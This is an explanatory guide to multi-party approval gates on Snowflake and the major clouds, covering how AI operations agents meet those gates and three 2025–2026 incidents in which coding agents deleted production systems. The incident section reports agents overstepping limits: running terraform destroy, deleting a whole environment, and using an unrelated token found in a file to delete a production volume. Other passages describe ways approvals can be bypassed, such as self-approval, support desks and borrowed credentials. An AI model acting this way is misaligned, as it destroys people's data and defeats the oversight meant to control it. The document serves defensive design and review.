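| `DISABLE_MULTI_FACTOR_AUTHENTICATION` | Turn off multi-factor authentication or reset passwords |
| `MODIFY_TRI_SECRET_SECURE` | Activate or deactivate the customer's own encryption keys |
| `MODIFY_PRIVILEGED_ROLE_GRANTS` | Give or remove powerful roles |
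| `MODIFY_CORTEX_GUARDRAILS` | Change the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features |
| `MODIFY_DATA_RETENTION_TIME` | Change how long Snowflake keeps old versions of data |
| `MODIFY_NETWORK_POLICY` | Change the network addresses from which users may connect |
| `MODIFY_SESSION_POLICY`, `MODIFY_AUTHENTICATION_POLICY`, `MODIFY_PASSWORD_POLICY` | Change the rules for sessions, sign-in and passwords |
| `MODIFY_OAUTH_INTEGRATION`, `MODIFY_EXTERNAL_OAUTH_INTEGRATION`, `MODIFY_SCIM_INTEGRATION` | Change how outside applications get access or how another system manages user accounts |

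Snowflake presents the feature as a defence against ransomware. An attacker with an administrator's account could deactivate the hospital's encryption key and make all its data unreadable at once. However, the 13 operations don't include deleting a table or database, or copying data out of Snowflake. Requiring approval for retention changes helps protect against deletion, because it stops an attacker from shortening the recovery period before deleting the data, but it doesn't prevent theft.

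Snowflake intercepts the SQL statement (SQL is the standard language for database commands) or the equivalent action in Snowsight, its web interface. A program that sends a protected statement should therefore need the same approval as a person using Snowsight, unlike a program that exports data from Google Vault.

### How a Snowflake policy names operations and approvers

A policy contains one or more rules, each of which lists operations and the users who can approve them. The hospital could write this one:

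```sql
CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY hospital_db.security.admin_approvals
AS $$
rules:
  - name: network_and_approval_changes
    operations: [MODIFY_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL, MODIFY_NETWORK_POLICY]
    approvers:
      users: ['AMIRA', 'BEN', 'CHLOE', 'DAN']
    required_approvals: 2
    self_approval_allowed: false
$$;
```

The policy takes effect when an administrator attaches it to the account with an `ALTER ACCOUNT` statement. Snowflake's *CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY* requires every policy to include `MODIFY_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL`, so once this one is attached, Amira needs two colleagues to agree before she can weaken or remove it. An operation can appear in only one rule, so an administrator can't add a second, laxer rule for it.

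By default, a rule requires two approvals and keeps a request open for three days, but customers can choose from one to 20 approvals and from one to 14 days. Self-approval is also on by default, and this is the default that most needs changing. If Amira is on the list of approvers, her approval of her own request counts as one of the two. A thief with her account would need approval from only one of the other three approvers instead of two. By the figures used earlier for AWS and Azure, that makes the thief about twenty times as likely to get the approvals needed. If a rule requires only one approval and leaves self-approval on, a listed administrator can approve her own change alone.

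Approvers must use multi-factor authentication and have a validated email address. Service users, the accounts that programs use, cannot be approvers. Snowflake also has a newer type of account for AI agents. Like service users, these accounts sign in non-interactively, according to Snowflake's *Jul 23, 2026* (2026), so the ban probably covers them too.

Snowflake also protects the approvers' accounts. Nobody can delete an approver who is named in an active policy, and an administrator needs approval to reset an approver's password or change their email address with SQL. AWS needed one-time codes to stop administrators from resetting approvers' sign-ins and voting in their names. Snowflake's protection doesn't cover outside identity providers, so if approvers sign in through one, the provider's administrators also need to be monitored.

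### Changing a network policy, step by step

Suppose the hospital is opening a clinic and Amira needs to let its computers connect to Snowflake. She adds the clinic's addresses to the network policy:

```sql
ALTER NETWORK POLICY hospital_network
  SET ALLOWED_IP_LIST = ('192.0.2.0/24', '198.51.100.0/24');
```

Snowflake blocks the statement and returns an error with a request ID. Nobody else knows about the request yet. Amira first has to give a reason, and the error message includes the statement for doing so:

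```sql
SELECT SYSTEM$UPDATE_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL_JUSTIFICATION(
  '<request_id>', 'New clinic: add 198.51.100.0/24');
```

This makes the request pending and emails the approvers, according to Snowflake's *SYSTEM$UPDATE_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL_JUSTIFICATION*. A script that stops at the error will wait for an approval that nobody has been asked to give. Amira can revise her reason while the request is pending, apparently even after the first approver has voted. Ben and Chloe could therefore approve the same statement based on different explanations.

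Each approver must add a comment to their vote. One rejection ends the request regardless of how many approvals it already has, as on Google Cloud. Amira can cancel her own request while it is pending by casting a vote against it:

```sql
SELECT SYSTEM$CAST_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL_VOTE('<request_id>', 'REJECT');
```

Snowflake's documentation is unclear about whether approvers can vote outside Snowsight, its web interface. The main guide says they must use an active Snowsight session, but *SYSTEM$CAST_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL_VOTE* describes voting by SQL statement as equivalent to voting on the web page. Both could be true if the statement works only inside Snowsight, which can also run SQL. If it works elsewhere, a program signed in as an approver could cast that approver's vote.

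After the second approval, Amira has to run her original `ALTER NETWORK POLICY` statement again, unchanged, within three days for the change to take effect. Otherwise, the request expires and she has to start again. With the longest request period, the change could happen up to 17 days after her first attempt.

Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Multi-party Approval is now generally available*, tested this sequence on a trial account in August, and the approved statement ran. When Kawabata changed one address range from `/8` to `/9`, Snowflake treated the statement as a new operation. With self-approval on and one approval required, a request went through before anyone had voted, which didn't match the documentation. Kawabata suggests that an earlier approval of the same statement may still have been valid. If so, one approval might cover more than one run, although Snowflake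 describes a request as finished once the statement has run. Customers should turn self-approval off and check whether they can run an approved statement twice.

Investigators can look up who requested and approved each operation, but the record may be up to two hours out of date, according to Snowflake's *MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL_REQUESTS view*. An alert that relies on it could arrive well after an attacker has made a change. If all the approvers are unavailable, the hospital can open a ticket asking Snowflake Support to intervene, so the support desk is another possible way around the approval requirement, as it is with AWS.

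### Whether approvers agree to an exact action

On both services, approvers approve an exact action, including its parameters. The type of action only determines whether approval is needed. Google shows the approver the old and new settings and makes the change itself after approval. Snowflake accepts only the statement it blocked, so Amira can't get approval to allow the clinic's addresses and then open the network to everyone.

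Approvers may still not see everything they need. According to Kawabata, an approver can review the operation, the requester and the justification, but Snowflake doesn't specify whether the page also shows the full SQL statement. Amira should put the addresses in her justification, and Ben should ask for the statement if he can't see it. Google also doesn't specify whether the approver of a Vault export sees the search that defines it, which could cover one mailbox or the whole hospital.

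The effect of an exact statement can also change before it runs. Amira's statement replaces the whole list of permitted addresses. If colleagues add a second clinic, with approval, while her request is waiting, running her statement would then remove that clinic. Google reduces this risk by blocking conflicting requests. Snowflake leaves Amira to check the current list before she runs the statement.

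Approving a specific action can also grant broad powers. Someone who approves domain-wide delegation in Workspace, or the assignment of Snowflake's top administrator role, can see exactly who or what will receive the access. But the approval doesn't limit how the recipient uses the access, which lasts until someone removes it.

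## How an AI agent requests a gated operation on each platform

Suppose the hospital has an operations agent, an AI model that can call the cloud's interfaces through tools. An engineer gives it two jobs: restore last week's patient records from the isolated backup, and cut backup retention from 90 days to 30 to save money. AWS requires approval for the restore but not for the retention cut. Azure's default is the opposite, and on Google Cloud the approval requirements for both jobs depend on what the hospital has set up.

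The table covers an agent that has its own account. On AWS, the agent works in the recovery account, and the air-gapped vault has an approval team. On Azure, the agent has ordinary backup permissions on a Recovery Services vault but no role on the vault's Resource Guard. On Google Cloud, the hospital has removed the agent's standing access and written an entitlement with an approver for each job.

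| Platform and job | Needs approval? | The agent's call | What comes back | How the agent learns the outcome | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, restore | Yes, from a recovery account | `CreateRestoreAccessBackupVault` | A vault in the state `CREATING` while the session is pending | Checks the vault's state | Starts the restore once the vault is `AVAILABLE` |
| AWS, shorten retention | No | `UpdateBackupPlan` | Success or an ordinary error | From the reply | Checks that the next backups succeed |
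| Azure, restore | Not by default | The vault's restore call | "Accepted", or an error | Checks the restore job | Tests the restored records |
| Azure, shorten retention | Yes, by default | The vault's policy call | A refusal, with no request to approvers | A person tells it | Repeats the call while it holds the role, or leaves the change to a person |
| Google Cloud, restore | Yes, with this setup | `createGrant`, then the restore call | A grant in the state `APPROVAL_AWAITED` | Checks the grant's state | Restores while the grant is active |
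| Google Cloud, shorten retention | Yes, with this setup | `createGrant`, then the call that changes the backup plan | A grant in the state `APPROVAL_AWAITED` | Checks the grant's state | Makes the change, then gives up the role |

AWS requires approval for access to the isolated copy and uses Vault Lock to control deletion, while Azure requires approval for changes that weaken the backups. A developer who has built an agent for one cloud therefore can't assume that the same jobs will need approval on the other.

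### Restoring from the isolated backup

If the agent's role on AWS lacks the `mpa:StartSession` permission, its call fails and CloudTrail logs a `CreateRestoreAccessBackupVaultFailed` event, according to AWS's *Requester tasks*. Approvers receive no email, so the agent should report the error to an administrator rather than wait for a vote.

If the agent has the permissions it needs, AWS replies with the new vault's name, its identifier and its state (`CREATING`, `AVAILABLE` or `FAILED`). AWS's *CreateRestoreAccessBackupVault* lists no separate state for a vault that is waiting for approval, so `CREATING` presumably covers the wait. The reply has the ordinary code for a successful call, so an agent that checked only the code might tell the engineer that the hospital had its records back while the vault was still waiting for approval.

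The agent can follow the vault's state with `DescribeBackupVault`, but a `FAILED` state comes with no reason. The approval session holds more detail. Whether the requester receives the session's identifier depends on the AWS service, and AWS Backup's response has no field for it. An agent with permission to list sessions could probably find the identifier by listing them. AWS's *GetSession* then returns the approvers' responses, the expiry time and a separate execution status. The agent should check the execution status too, because an approved operation can still fail, for example if an administrator has since removed the agent's permissions.

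Approval only gives the recovery account access to the backup. The agent still has to start the restore and check that the records open. It should tell the engineer that the access continues after the restore. The request has no field for an end date, although AWS calls the access temporary. AWS's documented procedure for revoking access starts in the account that owns the vault and needs the team's approval again.

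On Azure, the agent normally needs only a backup role to make the restore call, and it then checks the job until the restore finishes. If the hospital has added restores to the guard's critical operations, Azure refuses the call.

On Google Cloud, the restore call fails with a permission error because the agent doesn't yet have the role. The error doesn't alert an approver, so the agent has to search for entitlements it may use and then call `createGrant` with a duration and, if the entitlement requires one, a justification. Google Cloud returns the state `APPROVAL_AWAITED` and the time when the request will expire. The agent can look up its own requests with `searchGrants`. If an approver denies one, the record can include a reason, such as "Issue has already been resolved" in Google's sample. This is much more useful to an agent than a bare `FAILED`, because the agent can decide whether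 to stop, as it should in this case, or to change the request, for example by asking for one hour if the approver thought two was too long.

An agent that loses its connection just after sending a request can't tell whether the request arrived. AWS and Google Cloud both let the caller attach an identifier to the request in case it has to be sent again. With AWS's `CreatorRequestId`, the agent can retry a failed request without running the operation twice. Google Cloud ignores a repeated request if it has completed one with the same identifier in the last 60 minutes. The agent should save the identifier before sending the request so that it can use the same one in a retry. Otherwise, approvers on AWS could get two emails about one restore and have to work out whether both are genuine.

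### Shortening retention

The hospital's AWS approval team won't receive an approval request for the retention cut. None of the seven protected operations changes retention, and the tasks that AWS lists for requesters concern only access to vaults and the approval team itself. If the agent's role permits the change, AWS makes it immediately.

The new retention period applies only to later backups, and Vault Lock keeps the existing copies in the air-gapped vault. But the vault has a minimum retention period, and if the agent picks a shorter one, later copies into the vault will fail. The hospital could save a little on storage but stop getting new isolated backups, so the agent should check that the next copy succeeds as well as checking the reply to its own call. If the hospital wants a person to approve such changes, it can leave the permission out of the agent's role or add an approval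 rule to the software that runs the agent.

On Azure, the agent gets an error about insufficient permissions on the Resource Guard. If the hospital has followed Microsoft's advice and given the agent only the Backup Operator role, the call will probably fail earlier for missing vault permissions, because that role isn't meant for changing policies. The vault's administrator handles missing vault permissions and the security administrator handles the guard, so the agent should pass on the exact error and not just report that Azure refused.

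The agent probably can't activate a role on the guard through PIM, so the security administrator would have to assign one for a short period. For a retention change that takes five minutes and comes up once a year, it is simpler for the human backup administrator to request the role and make the change herself. The agent can still prepare the change by naming the policy, listing the backups that Azure would delete and estimating the saving.

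If the security administrator assigns the role to the agent, someone should tell the agent when it may proceed, because Azure has no pending request for it to check. Repeating the call every few minutes would be a poor substitute, because the change would go through as soon as the agent received a role on the guard, even if the role was for an unrelated job.

On Google Cloud, the agent requests a grant as it did for the restore. The hospital should keep restoring data and shortening retention in separate entitlements with separate custom roles. If one entitlement covered both, an approver who agreed to an urgent restore would also let the agent shorten retention.

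### Storing the task and stopping

Approvers have up to 24 hours to respond on AWS and usually on Google Cloud. AWS advises that multi-party approval may be a poor choice for operations that must run without delay. An AI model works from the text it receives in each session, so by the time approvers respond, it may have no record of the request unless the agent has saved one.

For the retention cut on Google Cloud, the hospital's agent could save this record:

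```json
{
  "job": "Cut patient-record backup retention from 90 to 30 days",
  "asked_by": "amira@hospital.example",
  "grant": "GRANT_ID",
  "request_id": "REQUEST_ID",
  "requested_at": "2026-12-04T09:10:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T09:10:00Z",
  "check_before_acting": [
    "Amira still wants this change",
    "Retention is still 90 days",
    "No restore or security incident is in progress"
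  ]
}
```

The record should contain no passwords or access tokens, because a thief could use them and many would expire during the wait. An ordinary scheduled program can check the grant's state and restart the agent when it changes, so the hospital doesn't have to run an AI model all night.

While it waits, the agent can stop or do unrelated work. It shouldn't take steps that assume approval, such as deleting the damaged records to make room for the restored ones, because the hospital may be left with neither if the approvers refuse. It also shouldn't send reminders every few minutes, which would teach approvers to ignore its messages.

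### Checking that the action still makes sense

The approvers decide based on the facts available when they vote, and those facts can change before the agent acts. Suppose they approve the retention cut on Monday evening. On Tuesday morning, staff discover that a faulty program has been corrupting patient records for six weeks. The only clean backups are more than 30 days old, and the cut would delete them on a platform that applies the new retention period to existing backups. The approval is still valid, but the agent should leave the retention period unchanged and ask Amira again.

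For the same reason, the agent should finish and test the restore before it shortens retention, even if the approvals arrive in the other order. The restore may show that last week's backup is bad and that the hospital needs an older one.

Before restoring a system, the agent should check whether someone else has already restored it. If a colleague restored it overnight and doctors have since entered new records, restoring over it again could erase those records. Restoring to a separate location first avoids this, although the hospital then needs someone to compare the two copies.

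These checks work on Azure and Google Cloud because approval gives the agent a role and the agent still has to make the call. On AWS, the approved operation runs automatically, so the agent has to check while the session is still pending. If the request no longer makes sense, an agent with the `mpa:CancelSession` permission can cancel the session. AWS includes this permission in its full-access policy for backups. An agent without it should ask an administrator to cancel.

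### Shutting down an agent with a request in progress

AWS runs an approved operation even if the agent that requested it is no longer running. Suppose the hospital shuts the agent down at nine in the evening because it has been behaving strangely, and a third approver votes yes at ten. AWS checks that the requester still has the necessary permissions and then creates the restore access vault. The agent's temporary credentials may have expired by then, but this probably makes no difference, since AWS describes the check in terms of permissions, and approval sessions can last longer than many temporary credentials. Whoever shuts down an agent on AWS should therefore also cancel its pending sessions or remove its permissions.

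On Azure and Google Cloud, if the agent has ended before its request is approved, nobody carries out the job, but the role still becomes active. It stays active until its end time unless someone removes it, and another program that uses the same account could use the role. Shutting down an agent on these platforms should include withdrawing its pending requests and removing its temporary roles.

A running agent's role can also expire before the agent finishes the job. Suppose the agent checks for approval every T minutes, needs J minutes to recheck the facts and do the job, and receives a role that lasts D minutes from approval. In the worst case, approval arrives just after a check and the agent notices it T minutes later, so the agent is certain to have enough time only if T + J ≤ D. With a one-hour role and a 20-minute job, it has to check at least every 40 minutes. If it checked only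 once an hour, and approval was equally likely to arrive at any point between checks, it would run out of time in a third of cases.

Frequent checks are a better solution to this than requesting the role for a whole day, which would let anyone who took over the agent have the role for a day. With Google's scheduled grants, the agent can instead request the role for a fixed hour and be ready when it starts.

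### Whose identity the request carries

Approvers on AWS see the principal that made the request, and Google Cloud names the requester in the grant. How much approvers can learn from this depends on how the hospital has set up the agent.

| Identity on the request | What the approver can tell | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Which agent asked | Who gave it the job |
| A shared service account | That some program using the account asked | Which agent asked, and for whom |
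| An engineer's | That the request came through her account | Whether she or an agent made it |

Teams often run several programs under one shared role because it is easy to set up. An entry in AWS's logs might then show only that `lambda-service-role` listed the storage buckets, according to Teleport, a company that sells access-control software. Its example uses AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents and connecting them to tools. By default, Teleport says, AgentCore's gateway checks a request's structure but doesn't pass the person's identity to the tool. Everyone's agents then have the same permissions, which are too broad for some users or too narrow for others.

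Developers can easily let an agent use an engineer's credentials instead. On 30 June 2026, AWS (2026) began letting customers' own applications find the accounts and roles assigned to a signed-in user and retrieve temporary credentials for them, so the user doesn't have to sign in again. But if the application is an AI agent and the user is the hospital's backup administrator, the agent can get far more access than most of its jobs need.

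The engineer's name on the request also misleads the approver. Suppose Amira's coding agent misreads an error message and, without her knowledge, requests access to the isolated backup under her name. A security lead approves the request because he knows she is careful. If he had phoned her first, she could have stopped it. The log will show that Amira made the request and he approved it, and an investigator won't be able to tell from those entries that only one person considered it.

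Borrowed credentials can weaken separation of duties. The platforms compare the requester's and approver's accounts, which normally belong to two people who have each thought about the request. When an agent makes the request from a person's account, the approver may be the only person who has thought about it. The danger is greater if an approver runs an agent under the account she votes with, because the agent might then be able to vote on her behalf. AWS requires an emailed code for each vote, but this gives little protection if the agent can also read her email. Approvers should keep agents out of both their voting and email accounts.

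Giving the agent its own identity makes the log clearer, but Amira could then tell the agent to request a role and approve the request herself. The platform would allow this because the requester and the approver are different principals. The hospital should treat whoever gave the agent the job as the requester and bar that person from approving the request. The platforms can't identify that person automatically, so the agent has to name them in its comment, and the approvers have to check.

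### AWS IAM for agents

AWS announced a preview of IAM for agents at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that every agent, and every sub-agent it starts, will have a verifiable identity with its own credentials. AWS says the aim is to give each agent an identity "with no more access than the person it's working for".

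The feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS's Security Token Service compares the program's actual environment with a template for the identity, then issues a short-lived credential, so the agent doesn't need a long-lived password that somebody could copy. The preview works with Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, which runs software in containers, and with AgentCore's runtime and gateway. AWS offers it free in its commercial regions.

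An agent can receive its credential as a JWT, a signed token that lasts at most an hour, or as an X.509 certificate, which lasts between one and 12 hours (12 by default). Both have shorter lifetimes than AWS's 24-hour approval session, so an agent that waits overnight will need a new credential for the same identity before it can check the outcome.

Giving an agent a separate identity does little to limit it if that identity has broad permissions. KBY Technologies warned that an agent running under a broad role has that role's full reach "whatever label its identity carries", and noted the day after the announcement that it was still unclear how AWS's agent identities relate to existing roles. AWS says an agent's access is limited to that of the person it works for, but that is still broad when the person is a backup administrator. The hospital should give the agent only the permissions its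 jobs require. It should also make a test request to see whether the approval portal shows the agent's identity or only its role name.

### Recording the person and the agent together

In April 2021, AWS introduced a source identity attribute to identify the person behind a role. It stays in the log even when someone uses one role to assume another (AWS, 2021). Trusted identity propagation goes further by passing details of the user along with a request, and the receiving service can use those details to decide what to allow (AWS, *Trusted identity propagation overview*). Since October 2024, developers have been able to call any AWS service in a single session that carries this information, and CloudTrail records the user in the `OnBehalfOf` field (AWS, 2024).

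These features can show that a request came from Amira's session, but not whether Amira or her agent made it. An enhanced version of trusted identity propagation, which AWS launched in late 2026, can help by letting a customer's identity provider (the system that handles sign-ins) add its own facts about a request to CloudTrail.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for agents that run on engineers' laptops. It works in four steps:

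1. A small program on the laptop asks for AWS credentials and looks for signs that an agent started it. Claude Code, for example, sets an environment variable with the number of its current session.
2. The program sends its finding to the identity provider. A feature of macOS 27 called App Attest lets the provider verify that the message came from an unaltered copy of the program.
3. The provider puts the finding into the token that the laptop exchanges for AWS credentials.
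4. CloudTrail records it with each call.

In the sample log entry, the user is `aidan`, the agent is `amp`, and other fields hold the agent's session number and the laptop's serial number. With these fields, an investigator could trace the deletion of a storage bucket to one conversation with one agent.

Customers can also use these facts in IAM policies. In Steele's example, a person can use a role to read certain files, but an agent using the same role on that person's behalf cannot. The hospital could probably use such a rule to stop agents from changing backup retention on AWS, where no approval gate covers the change, while still letting Amira make the change herself.

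The detection depends on the agent's cooperation. Steele calls it best-effort, says that a malicious agent could hide from it, and intends it to improve operations, not to lock systems down. The demonstration code was entirely AI-generated, and Steele had not reviewed it closely. A missing agent label therefore doesn't prove that a person made the call. For jobs that involve backups, running the agent under its own identity is safer than letting it use an engineer's identity and relying on detection.

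### Agent identities at Google and Microsoft

On Google Cloud, an agent with its own identity appears in the grant as the requester, but the identity lasts only as long as the resource that hosts the agent. If the hospital deletes and rebuilds that resource while the request is pending, the new agent will probably have a new identity and have to submit a new request. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a replacement agent, perhaps with different instructions, from using an approval given to the original agent.

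Microsoft's Entra agent identities also distinguish an agent from its user in the logs. As of late 2025, customers could give each agent identity a sponsor, a person responsible for the agent. The hospital should choose a sponsor who does not also approve the agent's access to the guard.

### What to tell the agent about a refusal

Developers usually want an agent to keep going after an error. If a script fails because a file has moved, a good agent finds the file and carries on. The same habit is harmful when an approval gate stops a call, because the hospital set up the gate to make the agent stop. The agent's instructions have to distinguish the two cases. The hospital could write:

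> Some operations need a person's approval. If a request is pending, save its details and wait. If the platform refuses an operation, or an approver denies it, stop the job and report the exact response to the person who assigned you the job. Do not try to get the same result another way, including through other accounts, tools or agents. If you are unsure whether an error comes from an approval control, assume it does. Before you act on an approval, check that the action is still needed and that the facts have not changed.

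The sentence about uncertainty is there because the replies can look alike. Azure returns a permission error when it refuses an operation, and Google Cloud returns one when an agent hasn't yet requested its role. On Google Cloud, requesting a grant from an entitlement that names the agent is the approved procedure, not a workaround. The hospital should list the entitlements that the agent may use for each job, so that it doesn't pick a broader one because the narrow one was slow.

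An expired request needs its own rule because no one has approved or rejected it. The agent could reasonably submit it once more after telling Amira that no one answered. If the second request also expires, a person should find out why the approvers aren't responding.

The instructions should also cover the comment or justification, which the agent writes and approvers rely on. A better description of the retention cut than "Routine storage optimization" would be: "Amira asked me to cut patient-record backup retention from 90 to 30 days to save storage costs. Backups older than 30 days may be deleted. I have not checked whether any legal rule requires us to keep them."

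## Cloud outages and deletions caused by AI agents

An AI agent can do serious damage without the platform refusing any of its requests. In three accidents between December 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted production systems using credentials that the platforms accepted as valid. The accidents, none of which involved an attacker, happened at AWS itself, at a teaching site hosted on AWS, and at a software company that used a smaller hosting provider.

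### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS engineers let it make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026 that a 13-hour interruption followed (Rosner-Uddin, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has described the original problem, the exact command or how engineers restored the service.

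According to employees, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not get a second person's approval, although such changes normally need sign-off from two humans, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It therefore seems that AWS already had a two-person rule and that an overly broad role let one engineer's agent bypass it.

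Amazon confirmed the interruption but disputed its cause and importance. It said the interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that no customers had inquired about the problem. It blamed a misconfigured role. It later added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". Amazon did not specify whether a colleague now reviews each change or only the request for access. If colleagues review only the request, an agent approved for a small repair could still delete an environment.

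Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that the disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Too little is on record to count the disruption as a second documented accident.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

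The best-documented case involves Alexey Grigorev, who runs the teaching community DataTalks.Club. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published as alexeyondata, gives a timeline of the evening of 26 February, when he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. He put that site in the same Terraform setup as the community's course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had recommended keeping them separate.

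Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. The accident then took four steps:

1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
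3. The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent reported that it could not finish the cleanup with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`. This command deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought the plan was logical and let it run.

The command deleted the network, the load balancers, the servers, and the database along with its automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The agent apparently used Grigorev's own AWS access, which allowed these deletions.

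Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, he tests them by building a database from the latest one and running a query on it. He also turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage. His agents no longer execute commands. He reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself, but he did not add a second reviewer. He told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes.

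### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 (date confirmed by the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

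The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. Deleting the volume, which held the production database, took nine seconds.

Crane says every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token covered the whole account because Railway's setup process made this the easiest choice. These limits restrict where a token works, but apart from permissions for third-party apps, Railway describes no limits on what a token can do. A token for managing production domains could therefore probably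 have deleted production volumes even with the narrowest limit.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can produce a plausible one whatever the cause. The confession does quote the safety rule that the agent said it had broken. That rule forbade destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code, so read literally it did not cover deleting a cloud volume.

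PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. The disruption therefore lasted about three days, and many early reports had wrongly described the loss as permanent.

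Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway says the deletion also made the backups look unavailable, and that it keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but it does not say which copy it used. Other customers can't count on the same recovery. After someone deleted a different customer's volume on 13 April, a Railway employee said in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the web dashboard.

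On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour undo period for deletions through the API. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as approval through a separate channel. Railway chose an undo period instead of an approver, which would have been enough here because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

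### What the three approval services would have changed

The answers below are judgements about what would have happened if each accident had happened to a customer of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud who had turned on that platform's approval service, as it stood in late 2026. Railway is not one of these platforms, and Cost Explorer is AWS's own system, so for those two accidents the answers assume a similar system run by a customer.

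| Question | Cost Explorer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AWS Multi-party approval have held the deletion? | No | No | No |
| Would Azure's Resource Guard have blocked it? | No | No | No |
| Would Google Cloud have required a temporary role? | Only without the engineer's standing access | Only without Grigorev's standing access | Only if the token had no standing access |
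| Would an approver probably have stopped it? | Unclear | Probably not | Possibly, if the request named production |
| Would a protected backup have limited the loss? | Probably little | Yes, to about a day's data | Yes, to about a day's data |

Neither the AWS nor the Azure service would have blocked the deletion of a live database, a disk or a whole environment, because none of these is on either service's list of protected operations. Azure's Resource Guard could at most have protected the backups, and a token as broad as PocketOS's might have included permissions over the guard too.

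Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager could have covered all three deletions, but only if the customer had first removed permanent access. The Cost Explorer engineer would then have had to request a role for the repair, and an approver might well have granted it without knowing that the agent would delete the environment. A role without permission to delete would have protected the environment more reliably. If the environment had been a Google Cloud project, a lien could also have blocked its deletion.

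For PocketOS, the boundary between projects would probably have mattered more than the approver. An agent with a role only on a staging project would have received an error when it tried to delete a production volume. But the actual agent looked for another credential when it ran into trouble, so PocketOS would have needed to apply the same limits to every credential the agent could read, including one meant for managing domains.

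Approval would probably have helped Grigorev least. The cleanup required permission to delete things, so the justification for requesting a temporary role would have been honest and reasonable. Grigorev read the agent's plan to run `terraform destroy` and found it sensible, and a colleague who knew less about the job would probably have agreed. A request that named the production database would have been more likely to alarm someone.

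Isolated backups would have made a larger difference. If Grigorev had copied his nightly backup to a logically air-gapped vault, Vault Lock would have kept `terraform destroy` from deleting the copy. AWS made the backup at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m., so he would have lost roughly 21 hours of data. He still controlled his account, so he would not have needed an approval team. With daily copies, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of reservations instead of facing a three-month gap. Customers should check that their platform's protected vaults accept the kind of database they run.

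Nobody has reported that the Cost Explorer accident destroyed data. The known harm was 13 hours of downtime, and a backup shortens downtime only if engineers can rebuild the rest of the system quickly.

Recovery periods also suit these accidents, because agents that delete live systems don't try to hide it. Grigorev found his site down soon after the command finished, and Crane noticed within minutes. A 48-hour soft delete would have covered both. Deletion protection is less certain to help, since Grigorev notes that someone can switch it off from the command line. When his agent's first method of deletion failed, the agent tried a more powerful one. It might have switched off the protection as well, unless its role lacked permission.

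### Whether the AI or the access was at fault

Amazon told the Financial Times that the Cost Explorer interruption was "user error, not AI error" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it. Both are right, because Amazon was explaining how the deletion was possible, while Gizmodo was asking why it happened.

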